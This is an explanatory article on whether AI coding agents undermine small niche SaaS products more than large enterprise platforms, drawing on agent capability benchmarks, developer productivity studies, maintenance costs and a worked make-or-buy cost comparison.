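# AI-assisted coding and competition in software as a service: small niche products and large incumbent platforms

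## What the claim says about small products and large platforms

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that runs on the vendor's servers and that customers pay for by subscription. A company may use SaaS for its payroll, its customer database, its project boards and a small tool that one designer uses to trim videos. The marketing-technology newsletter chiefmartec reported in 2026 that the average organisation tracked by Zylo, a software-management firm, runs 305 such applications and spends $55.7 million a year on them.

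Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write, test and revise software over many steps, and they have made a working program much cheaper to produce. Many investors and software people have concluded from this that small, specialised subscription products will lose their protection from competition, while large enterprise platforms will keep theirs. To judge that claim, we need to know what the protection consisted of.

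### How a subscription vendor earns money

A SaaS vendor writes one program and rents it to all its subscribers. Development costs roughly the same for a hundred subscribers as for a hundred thousand, and each extra subscriber adds only a little hosting and support. A hypothetical vendor spends $600,000 a year on development, charges each subscriber $108 a year, and pays $12 a year to serve each one. Each subscriber contributes $96, so the vendor breaks even at 6,250 subscribers. At 20,000, it takes in $2.16 million, spends $840,000, and keeps $1.32 million.

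The same arithmetic explains why customers subscribed. A firm with 50 people on this tool pays $5,400 a year, which would have bought at most a few weeks of one developer's time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether coding agents are turning software buyers into software makers, points out that a customer that builds its own software bears the whole development cost.

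Software vendors earn most of their subscription revenue from renewals. At Salesforce, the largest seller of customer-management software, subscriptions and support brought in $10.8 billion of the $11.3 billion in revenue for the quarter to July 2026, and customers had already contracted for another $66.3 billion, according to Salesforce (2026). Its finance chief put churn, the share of customers or revenue a vendor loses in a period, at about 8 percent of revenue at the end of the company's 2026 fiscal year, MarketBeat reported. At a steady 8 percent a year, a customer stays 12.5 years on average, and at 30 percent a little over three. With the same program at the same price, the invented vendor would earn $1,200 from an average subscriber at 8 percent churn and $320 at 30 percent.

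Net revenue retention is this year's revenue from last year's customers, as a percentage of what they paid last year. If customers who paid $1 million cancel $80,000 of it and buy $130,000 more, retention is 105 percent, and the vendor's revenue grows even without new customers. Seat pricing means charging a subscription for each named user.

Investors use "moat" to mean a lasting advantage that lets a firm keep its customers and prices despite competition. The advantage may come from a trusted brand, data nobody else has, the number of people already using the product, or switching cost, which is everything a customer must spend or risk to move to another product. High development costs also keep rivals out, but only while they stay high.

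### A screen recorder and a customer system

Screen Studio is a screen recorder for Mac computers. It automatically zooms in on the cursor and smooths the movement, so that a product demonstration or tutorial looks edited. The reseller Techjockey lists it at $29 a month or $108 a year and describes the maker as founded in 2022 with at most 100 employees. One person can choose it, install it and drop it, and no other department's work depends on it. The videos it produces still play after the subscription ends.

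Salesforce's main product is a customer relationship management system (CRM), which businesses use to keep track of their customers. The company had revenue of $41.5 billion in fiscal 2026 and loaded 112 trillion records into its data product that year, according to its *FY26 Annual Report*. Customers keep contacts, deal histories, support tickets and marketing interactions in the CRM (Henriques, Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*). For many firms it is the system of record, meaning they treat its data as the authoritative version. Other vendors' programs read from it and write to it. A firm that leaves has to move its records, rebuild those connections and retrain its staff while continuing to sell.

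### Three threats that the debate often merges

A customer may build its own tool instead of buying one. *The SaaS Extinction Test* gives a first-hand account of building an internal dashboard with a coding agent at the start-up RunLLM, where buying a commercial one never came up. The dashboard took about an hour to build, and getting it to run securely behind the company's login took about four more. Cursor replaced Sanity, a content management system it had been paying for, with its own setup. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at tens of thousands of dollars in recurring fees, but also reports a Sanity spokesman's reply that the product supports collaboration in ways Cursor's setup cannot easily match. Cursor has an interest in the story because it sells coding tools. In both cases the customer now has to maintain the software itself.

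A cheaper rival may enter the market. Reframed, for example, is a free, open-source Mac screen recorder with cursor zooms and automatic captions, which its developer, jkuri, presents as an alternative to Screen Studio. Customers can switch without building or maintaining anything, and the original vendor has to compete on price or quality with a seller who may not want any money.

The third possibility is that a general AI assistant does the job and no separate application exists. Malo and colleagues searched for open-source alternatives to twelve commercial products. All six they found for Screen Studio appeared after February 2025, when coding agents arrived, but they found no new ones for QuillBot, which sells a tool that rewords sentences. This is probably because chatbots can do the same job, although the study did not measure this. In that case, customers' money moves to the AI subscription,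 and adding features to QuillBot would not obviously bring it back.

These threats call for different defences. Reliability and support protect a vendor well against a customer's home-made tool but less well against a competent rival, which can offer them too. In *Good news*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Immerman and Rodriguez (2026) divide the pessimists' case similarly, but they separate rivals into existing vendors that use AI to enter each other's markets and a flood of new entrants that undercut on price.

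Large platforms face a further pressure even if no other product replaces theirs. If AI agents do work that employees used to do inside a program, the customer needs fewer seats. A firm with 500 seats at $1,200 each per year pays $600,000. If it cuts 150 seats, it pays $420,000, and the vendor's net revenue retention from that account is 70 percent even though the customer has not left. Axios's *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) reports that Billy Fitzsimmons, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Sandler, named "seat-compression and vibe coding" as separate worries during the sell-off of February 2026. Vibe coding means describing a program in plain words and letting an AI write it.

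### The claim at its strongest

Stated carefully, the argument about small products and large platforms has these steps.

1. A narrow product's main protection was the cost of writing it. Its customers hold little data in it, connect little to it and can leave in an afternoon.
2. Coding agents have cut that cost, so customers, new sellers and general assistants can all supply the same function.
3. The price therefore falls towards the cost of the cheapest substitute. This can happen without a single cancellation, because a customer that could credibly build the tool itself can bargain as if it were about to.
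4. A large platform's protection lies mostly in the data it holds, its connections to other systems and the risk of leaving. Cheaper code does not remove these.
5. So the platform keeps its customers and prices, and may take over functions that small vendors used to sell.

The argument depends most on steps 1 and 4. Step 1 assumes that customers of small products were paying for code, but they may have been paying for upkeep, support or the developer's good design choices. Step 4 assumes that agents are good at writing programs but can't help customers move between them. Even Immerman and Rodriguez, who are optimistic about software companies, expect agents to do much of the migration work and think switching costs may be the one barrier to competition that really changes.

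### How the argument arose in early 2026

On 12 January 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. At the end of the month it released eleven free plug-ins, each for one white-collar function, such as sales, financial analysis or legal review. Investors first sold shares in legal and data businesses such as Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom, and the selling then spread across the software sector. Jeffrey Favuzza, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", and others adopted the name. Software shares lost about a quarter of their value by late February. By October they had reached new highs for the year, as Sunil (2026) reported in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, but they fell sharply again in November.

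The trigger was a plug-in that reviews contracts, which is a general assistant doing a specialised job, but much of the argument that followed was about customers writing their own software. Kahn (2026), in *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, describes investors as merging these ideas, so that whether AI performs the task or writes a bespoke program for it, businesses stop buying software.

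That first argument applied to large companies too. Kahn's list of the supposed victims includes Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft as well as hundreds of niche firms. The division by size was a correction to that argument. Drawing on economists who study the firm, Kahn sketched a market that splits in two, in which companies keep buying accounting and personnel software from established vendors while niche application makers compete more and more with tools their customers build in-house.

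### Who holds which version

The view that most SaaS is doomed was held mainly by investors selling shares in February, and commentators have mostly described it to dispute it. Selland (2026) defends a slow version in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong*. He argues that AI companies are already attacking personal productivity software, while enterprise systems such as Salesforce and Workday are "safer for now, but not safe" because they will probably lose ground one workflow at a time. Malo and colleagues consider the near-total disappearance of paid application software by 2036 as an extreme hypothesis and do not forecast it.

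A more common view is that only weakly embedded products are in trouble. *The SaaS Extinction Test* gives three criteria for judging a product: whether it is a system of record, whether it does more than help people automate a single workflow, and whether it is critical to the customer's operations. Meeting one of them is probably enough for a product to be safe. Salesforce and Workday pass. PagerDuty does badly because its core job is to read data stored in another company's product and wake an engineer when a threshold is crossed.

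In *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead*, the research firm Forrester sorts products in a similar way, but for different reasons. It expects trouble for horizontal point products, which do one job for firms in any industry and are easy to leave, and better odds for vertical software, which serves a single industry. It also sees a risk to the big suites, because new layers of AI agents may sit on top of them and customers may then deal mainly with those layers.

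The third camp thinks the moats survive. Immerman and Rodriguez argue that the value of a software company never lay in its code, since otherwise free open-source programs or cheap programmers abroad would have put these companies out of business years ago. The argument is good, but open source is an imperfect precedent because somebody still had to choose the free program, adapt it and keep it running, and agents may cut the cost of that labour as well. Immerman and Rodriguez also write for a firm that invests in software companies, and they concede that thin front ends over commodity functions are vulnerable, which brings them close to the middle camp. Henriques and co-authors base their case on data, because an agent closing a sale still needs the customer's history, and Salesforce has it. They noted in August 2026 that the pessimists had retreated from predicting the death of SaaS to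 a milder forecast of weaker pricing power and thinner margins. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said simply that agents will use existing software to get their work done.

### Size is a stand-in for other things

The mechanisms behind the claim concern how complex the software is, how deeply a customer's work depends on it, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. None of them is about size, although the popular form of the claim divides products into small and large. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) classifies business applications by complexity, specificity to the firm and exposure to regulation, without using headcount or revenue. It concludes that the case for building is strongest for simple utilities and for custom applications that set a firm apart.

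Size correlates with these properties to some degree, because a product that many departments use collects data and connections as it grows, and buyers trust a vendor partly because others already do. But some of the largest companies make word processors, spreadsheets and presentation programs, which Selland still classes as exposed because each seat serves one person who can switch alone. A ten-person firm, meanwhile, could be well protected if its program kept the controlled-drug register for veterinary clinics. An inspector may ask to see those records, so a clinic would be foolish to replace the program with something an employee built over a weekend.

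"Size" can also refer to the vendor, the product or the customer. Malo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by comparing one customer's workflow at a time. A company that uses a professional image editor only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files can replace it with software that does those things, while a design studio cannot. Whether a company can replace a large platform likewise depends on what it uses the platform for. RunLLM's home-made dashboard, which took an hour to write, pulls its customer data from the company's CRM, so the firm still relies on one kind of commercial software after passing over another.

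## Which software costs coding agents have cut

Writing the code was the smaller part of the work on RunLLM's dashboard, even though only employees would see it. A commercial product goes through more stages and has to keep working for years, and agents have cut the cost of some stages much more than others.

### From a request to a maintained feature

A company adding automatic captions to its screen recorder must first specify which languages they cover, whether viewers can switch them off, and whether the audio may leave the user's computer. Agents can draft a specification and point out gaps in it, but they lack information about what subscribers will pay for. They also do worse when the request is vague. Klotz concludes from surveys of the field that language models work best on self-contained, well-specified tasks that resemble their training data, and worse on tasks that need deep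 knowledge of a business or involve several systems.

Agents contribute most to writing code. An agent reads the existing program, plans the change, edits the necessary files, writes tests, runs them and corrects what fails. The developer saves the work as commits, which are sets of related changes with a short description, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge those changes into the main version of the program.

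Another developer reviews the pull request, checking whether the captions drift out of time in a long recording and whether the new code sends audio somewhere it shouldn't. An agent can summarise the changes, run the tests and flag suspicious lines, but many teams still want a person to approve the result, partly because generated code can contain security flaws.

To release the feature, the company packages a new version, distributes it and deals with whatever breaks on customers' machines. Agents can write the release scripts and notes. They have more trouble with enterprise software. On a test called SaaSBench, they struggled to configure and connect the software's many components.

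The software then needs maintenance as Apple changes how macOS grants permission to record the screen, the transcription library turns out to have a security hole, and customers ask for Portuguese support. Klotz says agents already diagnose bugs, write patches and restructure old code. He says agents that monitor running software and detect and repair faults on their own are still emerging.

### How long a task agents can finish

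The most widely quoted measure of coding agents comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then let an agent attempt the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human would take, and the agent may finish much faster.

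Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to these figures and found that the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95 percent interval: 102 to 154), or roughly sevenfold growth each year. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes. The longest horizon in the series, for a model from April 2026, is 17.4 hours, a little over two working days. METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, and Malo and colleagues left models above that limit out of the trend.

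An agent that succeeds half the time is of little use to a software company unless the company can cheaply identify the failures. At 80 percent success, the April model's horizon drops to 3.1 hours. If a feature needs five such tasks and each succeeds independently, all five will succeed only about a third of the time. The horizon also doesn't measure what happens after an agent submits its answer, such as whether anyone can still change the code a year later.

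The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with allowance for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changes by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 17.4 hours could be 8 or 40. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

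The series that Malo and colleagues used stops in April 2026. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the strongest models were running out of tasks hard enough to measure them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The old trend pointed to a similar length, since 17.4 hours in April, doubling every 129 days, comes to about 39 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

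The gains were weaker on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Companies that build AI have also begun to measure how well agents do the work that employees give them. OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

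*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with the benchmarks. At 80 percent success, the horizon that benchmarks imply is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. In one comparison, the benchmark figure is 26.7 hours and OpenAI's is about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. Critics object that some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the internal figure. AI research is also harder than adding captions to a screen recorder. Still, a software company's developers hand over unclear requests and messy old code too, so benchmark hours probably overstate what the company can safely delegate.

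### Whole applications and the price of a run

Vibe Code Bench tests whether an agent can build a working web application from a short specification, which is closer to what a software buyer would want to know. The agent has up to five hours, or 1,000 turns. A test program then clicks through the application, and a test passes if at least 90 percent of its steps succeed. Malo and colleagues compared nine recent models, which scored between 86 and 92 percent.

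Those percentages are averages over tests, so they don't mean that 92 percent of the applications worked. At that rate, an application with 25 tests would fail two of them, and a failure on the login page could make the whole application unusable. The benchmark also gives the agent a prepared environment, so it skips some of the setup a customer would face, and it does not cover security, connections to other systems or continued operation. Other recent coding tests leave more room for improvement. On FrontierSWE, which covers recent Gemini, Grok and open-weight models, the best average score was 65.5.

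Malo and colleagues found that the lowest cost of solving 60 percent of the tasks in Aider, a set of coding tasks, fell from $186.50 in December 2024 to $4.80 eight months later, a 39-fold drop. These figures cover only the use of the model, not the work of writing the request, checking the answer and running the program afterwards. Companies won't necessarily spend less on agents as a result, because they may give them far more to do. Some researchers at OpenAI ran up coding-agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

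The Craft suite, an open-source project that set out to reimplement Photoshop, Word, AutoCAD and nine other well-known programs, is an extreme example of code that was cheap to produce. Malo and colleagues counted 11,760 commits and 2.6 million lines of code in its first twelve days of public development, and at least 61 percent of the commits credited an AI co-author. The project's own roadmaps list nine of the twelve applications as alpha and three as pre-alpha, with a median estimate of 50 percent readiness for real work. Meanwhile, 876 outsiders had opened pull requests, each of which a person or a program had to check.

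### More commits, fewer extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code turns into software that people can use. They followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. The tools span three generations. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests the next lines as the developer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, edit many files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take an assignment and return a pull request.

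Developers often adopt a tool just as they get busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the extra output to the tool. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier and had also opened a pull request on the matching date. They used the earlier year because many people who seemed not to be using AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. They divided each person's weekly output by their average before adoption, tracked the difference between the pair for 30 weeks, and relied mainly on weeks 21 to 30, after the early burst of experimenting.

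They then ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed no lasting gain in commits, and developers who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines, gained about 23 percent. The gain for interactive agents was 109 percent, so busy spells cannot explain most of it.

The table gives the percentage increase at each stage. The last column adds up the effects of the three generations. Demirer and colleagues round these totals to 180 percent for commits, 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases.

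| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | none | 30 |

Autonomous agents have no entry for releases because they cannot publish releases themselves. More verbose code may inflate the first two rows, but not the counts of commits or releases.

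The gains vary widely across developers and tools. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. Claude Code users published 29 percent more releases, while the estimated increases for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero. This difference may arise because more skilled developers chose Claude Code.

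The release figure could be too low for late 2026. The agents in the study date from 2025, and among early Claude Code users the gain in commits rose sharply when a stronger model, Opus 4.5, arrived that November. Counting releases can also miss gains, since a team that ships once a month can put twice as many features in each release without raising its count. The figure could also be too high as a measure of useful output, because the researchers could not measure quality directly and found that app stores filled with new apps without any rise in total use. The study covers only public projects, so it is weak evidence about enterprise software or tools that a company builds for itself.

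In a randomised trial from 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down by 19 percent, but newer tools have made that result out of date.

### Why unlimited code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The gains depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1, much more code can largely make up for a shortage of reviewers. Below 1, code and review have to grow together, and near 0, extra code adds nothing without extra review. The researchers estimated the elasticity at 0.25 from the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete acts only on the writing of code.

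A simplified version with a single stage makes the consequence easy to see. Let A be the AI's output, H the human effort and Y the finished result, with A and H carrying equal weight and all three starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, they are related like this:

1/Y³ = ½ × 1/A³ + ½ × 1/H³

The exponent is 3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (1 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 3. If the AI's code output doubles while human effort stays the same, the finished result rises by 21 percent. If the AI's output grows without limit, the first term goes to zero, 1/Y³ equals ½, and Y is the cube root of 2, or about 1.26, so the finished result rises by only 26 percent.

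The researchers' fitted weights are less strict, with three quarters on the previous stage's output and one quarter on human effort, which raises the limit for a single stage to 59 percent. But five such stages separate a line of code from a release, and each absorbs part of the gain. Applied five times, the formula implies that unlimited code would raise releases by about 9 percent. Autocomplete more than tripled the lines written and raised releases by a measured 10 percent. By these numbers, it had already produced nearly all the gain in releases that faster typing could give.

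The formula holds H fixed, but a developer who no longer writes code can spend that time reviewing. If writing used to take half the day and all of that time moves to review, H doubles, and in the single-stage example unlimited code multiplies the result by 2.5. The 26 percent limit therefore applies only where people divide their hours as before. The 30 percent gain in releases already includes any shift in hours that developers made, which suggests either that they shifted little or that review wasn't the only thing limiting releases. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised. It has two adjustable numbers and fits five data points.

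### When agents take over review

In their model, an agent's output is useless until somebody has checked it. If agents open 200 pull requests a day and a reviewer can check 20, the company can use only 20. An agent that summarises changes and flags the risky lines might let the same reviewer check 60, which would triple output. In the single-stage example with unlimited code, finished output also rises in exact proportion to H, so better tools for reviewers help far more at that point than better tools for writing code.

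Even if agents could supply any number of fully reviewed pull requests without human help, work on projects would rise by at most 59 percent and releases by at most 32 percent under the fitted weights, because people would still decide which projects to take on and when a version was fit to ship. The measured gains of 53 and 30 percent are close to these limits. The agents of 2025 may have already achieved most of the gains possible while people still make those two decisions, but the match could equally be a coincidence, because the weights come from data on people who used autocomplete in 2022.

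Agents are moving beyond writing code into later stages of development. Interactive agents raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code, and autonomous agents raised pull requests by twice as much as commits. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software shipped to narrow as this continues.

How much agents cut the cost of review depends on what the reviewer is checking. Their record on OpenAI's training runs suggests they are good at checks with a definite answer, such as whether the tests pass or the captions match the audio. Models did badly in METR's November tests on the sort of judgement needed to decide whether a feature is worth having or whether new code will be hard to change next year. An agent that reviews its own model's code may also share the blind spots that produced the mistakes.

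A team can also skip human review and accept more errors, which is reasonable for a dashboard that ten colleagues use but not for a payroll system. The cost of producing software has therefore probably fallen most where errors do little harm, as in many small tools.

### Years of upkeep

By an old rule of thumb, 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost comes after the first version. Klotz, who cites the rule, gives a full range of 40 to 80 percent, from work published between 1980 and 2002. Suppose a program costs $1 million over its life, including $300,000 for the first version. If agents cut the cost of the first version by 90 percent but don't change the cost of upkeep, the total falls to $730,000, a saving of 27 percent. If they also halve the cost of upkeep, the total falls to $380,000.

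Klotz uses the rule to argue that people who predict the end of subscription software may be looking at the smaller part of the cost. The warning is fair but easy to overstate, because the rule divides spending by date rather than by kind of work, and so counts new features added after the first version as upkeep. Adding Portuguese captions in year three is upkeep by this definition, but it is also the sort of well-specified coding job that agents do well. Agents have probably made this kind of upkeep cheaper, while answering customers, watching the servers and deciding what to fix still cost much of what they did before.

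Agents may also make upkeep harder. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 open-source projects after they started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with changes in 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it. The study identified adopters by the configuration files that Cursor users leave in a project. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain had disappeared two months later. The lasting effects were a 30 percent rise in warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults and a 41 percent rise in the complexity of the code.

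The researchers also found that projects with more warnings and more complex code developed more slowly in later months, so a team could lose the speed it had gained from the agent. In the million-dollar example, if upkeep costs rose by the same 41 percent, to $987,000, the program with the nearly free first version would cost slightly more over its lifetime than the hand-written one. Nobody has shown that upkeep costs rise by the same percentage as complexity, so this calculation only indicates the possible size of the effect.

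The slowdown that He and colleagues observed may partly reflect older tools. Most of their projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, before or just after its agent mode became the default, and half had no more than three contributors. Demirer and colleagues, who followed developers through 2025, found gains in commits that lasted for the full 30 weeks. Both results can be true, since a developer can keep committing more code while the program gets harder to work on. Complexity may also matter less if agents maintain the code, because an agent can read a tangled file faster than a person can and will restructure it when asked.

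The first widely used coding agents came out in February 2025, so even the oldest programs they wrote have been through less than two years of operating-system updates, staff departures and customer requests.

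## When a customer builds instead of subscribing

Companies had to choose between making things and buying them long before software existed. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist, even though prices can co-ordinate production, because using the market costs something. A buyer has to find out what suppliers charge, negotiate, and sign a contract before it knows exactly what it will need. A firm therefore takes on work until organising one more task itself would cost as much as buying it, or as much as another firm would spend organising it. Coase expected management costs and mistakes to increase as a firm's tasks became less alike, as they do when a property manager writes its own accounting software.

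In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) explains that the market usually works well for generic goods because the buyer can switch suppliers. In-house production gains the advantage as buyer and supplier become dependent on each other through investments that would lose value in any other use. For example, a software buyer may start with many bidders, spend a year fitting one vendor's system to its own processes, and have only that vendor to negotiate with at renewal.

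Firms mostly bought their largest systems, although by this reasoning they should have written many of them themselves, because those systems involve the most investment that is useless elsewhere. They bought because vendors spread development costs over many customers, and that saving outweighed the risk of depending on one seller.

### What each option costs

Malo and colleagues turn the make-or-buy question into a list of costs that a customer would have to add up over T months:

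Cost of buying = (p₁ + … + p_T) + I + A + S

Cost of building = B + V + M + (h₁ + m₁) + … + (h_T + m_T) + λF

On the buying side, p is the monthly price, I is the cost of connecting the product to the customer's other systems, and A is the cost of administration, such as adding users and managing the contract. S is the cost of being locked in, for example when the vendor raises the price and the customer can't easily leave.

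On the building side, B is the cost of writing the first version and V is the cost of checking it, both including the coding agent's usage fees. M is the cost of migrating from the old product. The monthly costs are hosting, h, which includes any AI model that the tool calls while running, and maintenance, m. The last term, λF, is the expected cost of failure, so a one-in-ten chance of a failure that costs $30,000 counts as $3,000.

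Building is the better choice if its cost, plus an adjustment for convenience, control and trust, is lower than the cost of buying. These factors are hard to price, and the adjustment can favour either building or buying. Malo and colleagues let B, V, m and F vary with the capability of the agents, but not M or h. In their formula, better agents therefore don't change the cost of migration, and whether that is right matters a lot for a large platform.

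They offer the formula as a guide to what a proper test should measure, and they give no estimates for it. The example below uses invented figures for two customers, each deciding whether to renew a subscription for 36 months. A developer's time costs $100 an hour. One customer pays $25 a month for each of 40 seats on a niche tool. The other pays $150 a month for each of 1,000 seats on a platform.

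| Cost over 36 months | Niche tool, 40 seats | Platform, 1,000 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $36,000 | $5,400,000 |
| Integration and administration | $5,000 | $600,000 |
| **Total for buying** | **$41,000** | **$6,000,000** |
| Implementation | $4,000 | $0 |
| Verification | $4,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Migration and retraining | $6,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Hosting | $3,600 | $360,000 |
| Maintenance | $10,800 | $1,800,000 |
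| Expected failure | $3,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Total for building** | **$31,400** | **$7,160,000** |

The table sets the cost of lock-in at zero for both customers, which favours buying, and the cost of writing the platform at zero, which favours building.

### The niche tool

The 40-seat customer saves $9,600, or 23 percent, by building. Before agents, one developer might have taken 15 weeks to write the tool, at a cost of $60,000. Building would then have cost $87,400 in total, more than twice as much as buying. Building now costs less than buying entirely because implementation is cheaper. But implementation is down to 13 percent of the cost of building, so if agents wrote the tool for free, the customer would save only another $4,000. Any larger saving would have to come from checking, migration, upkeep or fewer failures.

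The saving is also easily lost. The budget covers three hours of maintenance a month, and the saving disappears if the work takes a little under six. The customer spends $14,000 on implementation, verification and migration before it saves anything. If the other costs of building and subscribing are spread evenly over the 36 months, it breaks even in the 22nd month. Coding agents have been in wide use for about that long, so hardly any customer has yet seen such a tool pay for itself on this schedule.

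A firm choosing its first tool has no records to migrate and must train its staff whether it builds or buys, so building costs it less than it would an existing subscriber, about $25,400. The first effect of customers building their own tools should therefore be purchases that never happen, which vendors don't record as cancellations. In a McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one purchase for this reason.

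### How many seats make building worthwhile

Most of the cost of building doesn't depend on the number of users, while the cost of a subscription grows with every seat. Suppose that migration and retraining cost $150 a person and that all other building costs are fixed, as are the subscription's integration and administration costs. For n seats over 36 months, buying then costs $5,000 + $900n and building costs $25,400 + $150n, so building is cheaper from 28 seats. When implementation cost $60,000, the threshold was 102 seats.

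A customer with five seats pays $4,500 in subscriptions over the three years. Even if it skips formal testing, moves no old records and runs the tool on an office laptop, one hour of upkeep a month would cost $3,600, leaving $900 for everything else. Someone might still build the tool for fun, or without counting evening hours as a cost, but a five-person firm that values its time will keep subscribing.

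Price affects the threshold just as strongly. At Screen Studio's price of $108 a year, with the other assumptions unchanged, building becomes cheaper than subscribing only at 118 seats. The cheapest niche tools are therefore the least likely to be replaced by software their customers build. The most exposed tools charge $25 a seat or more and sell to teams of several dozen people.

By the same arithmetic, a customer with 150 seats at $25 should have written its own tool years ago, before agents, but most such customers didn't. Some of the invented costs may be too low, since a tool with more users needs more support, more permissions and more care with changes. Buyers may also put a high value on things in the adjustment term, such as having someone else to hold responsible when the tool breaks. So the true thresholds are probably higher than 28 and 102, although the fall between them should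 still be large.

### The platform

Building would cost the 1,000-seat customer 19 percent more than buying even if agents wrote the entire program for free, so the customer would still renew. Migration and retraining alone would cost $3 million, or $3,000 a user. This is the strongest part of the case for large platforms.

But the margin is thin. If the other costs of building fell by a little more than 16 percent, from $7.16 million to $6 million, the two options would cost the same. A 39 percent fall in migration and retraining costs alone would also be enough. The platform's advantage depends partly on the formula's assumption that migration costs stay constant as agents improve, which people who expect agents to do much of the migration work would reject. Lock-in could also almost close the gap, since buying would cost $1.15 million more if the vendor raised its price by 20 percent in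 the second year and again in the third.

The estimate could also be wrong in ways that favour buying. The $1 million for expected failure might represent a 10 percent chance of a $10 million failure, such as a month without invoices. If the chance were 25 percent, the expected cost would be $2.5 million, and nobody has good data on how often in-house systems of this size fail. Most finance directors would also pay more than $1 million to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million.

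A customer can also build around a platform without replacing it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 users only file requests and read reports. Their seats cost $1.08 million over 36 months. If an in-house tool for those tasks cost $300,000, the customer would save $780,000 and keep the platform for everyone else. The saving would shrink or disappear if the vendor charged for connecting the tool to the platform. Klotz expects most replacement inside large companies to work this way, with firms keeping the vendor's core system and writing their own modules around it.

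The drug maker Sanofi, with about 75,000 employees, is trying something similar. It is reducing its use of ServiceNow, a platform for handling internal requests, according to 李's Chinese-language article *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*. It uses coding agents to build its own AI agents for tasks such as reporting equipment faults. Sanofi wants to move 80 percent of the work that now goes through ServiceNow, other software and outsourcing firms, and to save at least $10 million a year. Its chief digital officer said the change had met considerable resistance in his own team. Sanofi still buys software, since the new agents rely on a product from the start-up Elementum and on data it keeps with Snowflake, a cloud data company.

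### Small firms that left Salesforce

Some small companies are replacing their enterprise software, though the world's largest may be in no hurry to do so. The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* describes five firms with between 20 and 70 staff that ended contracts with Salesforce or its competitor HubSpot in the first half of 2026 and switched to applications they had built with AI tools. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* (2026) puts the cut in their software costs at 40 to 80 percent.

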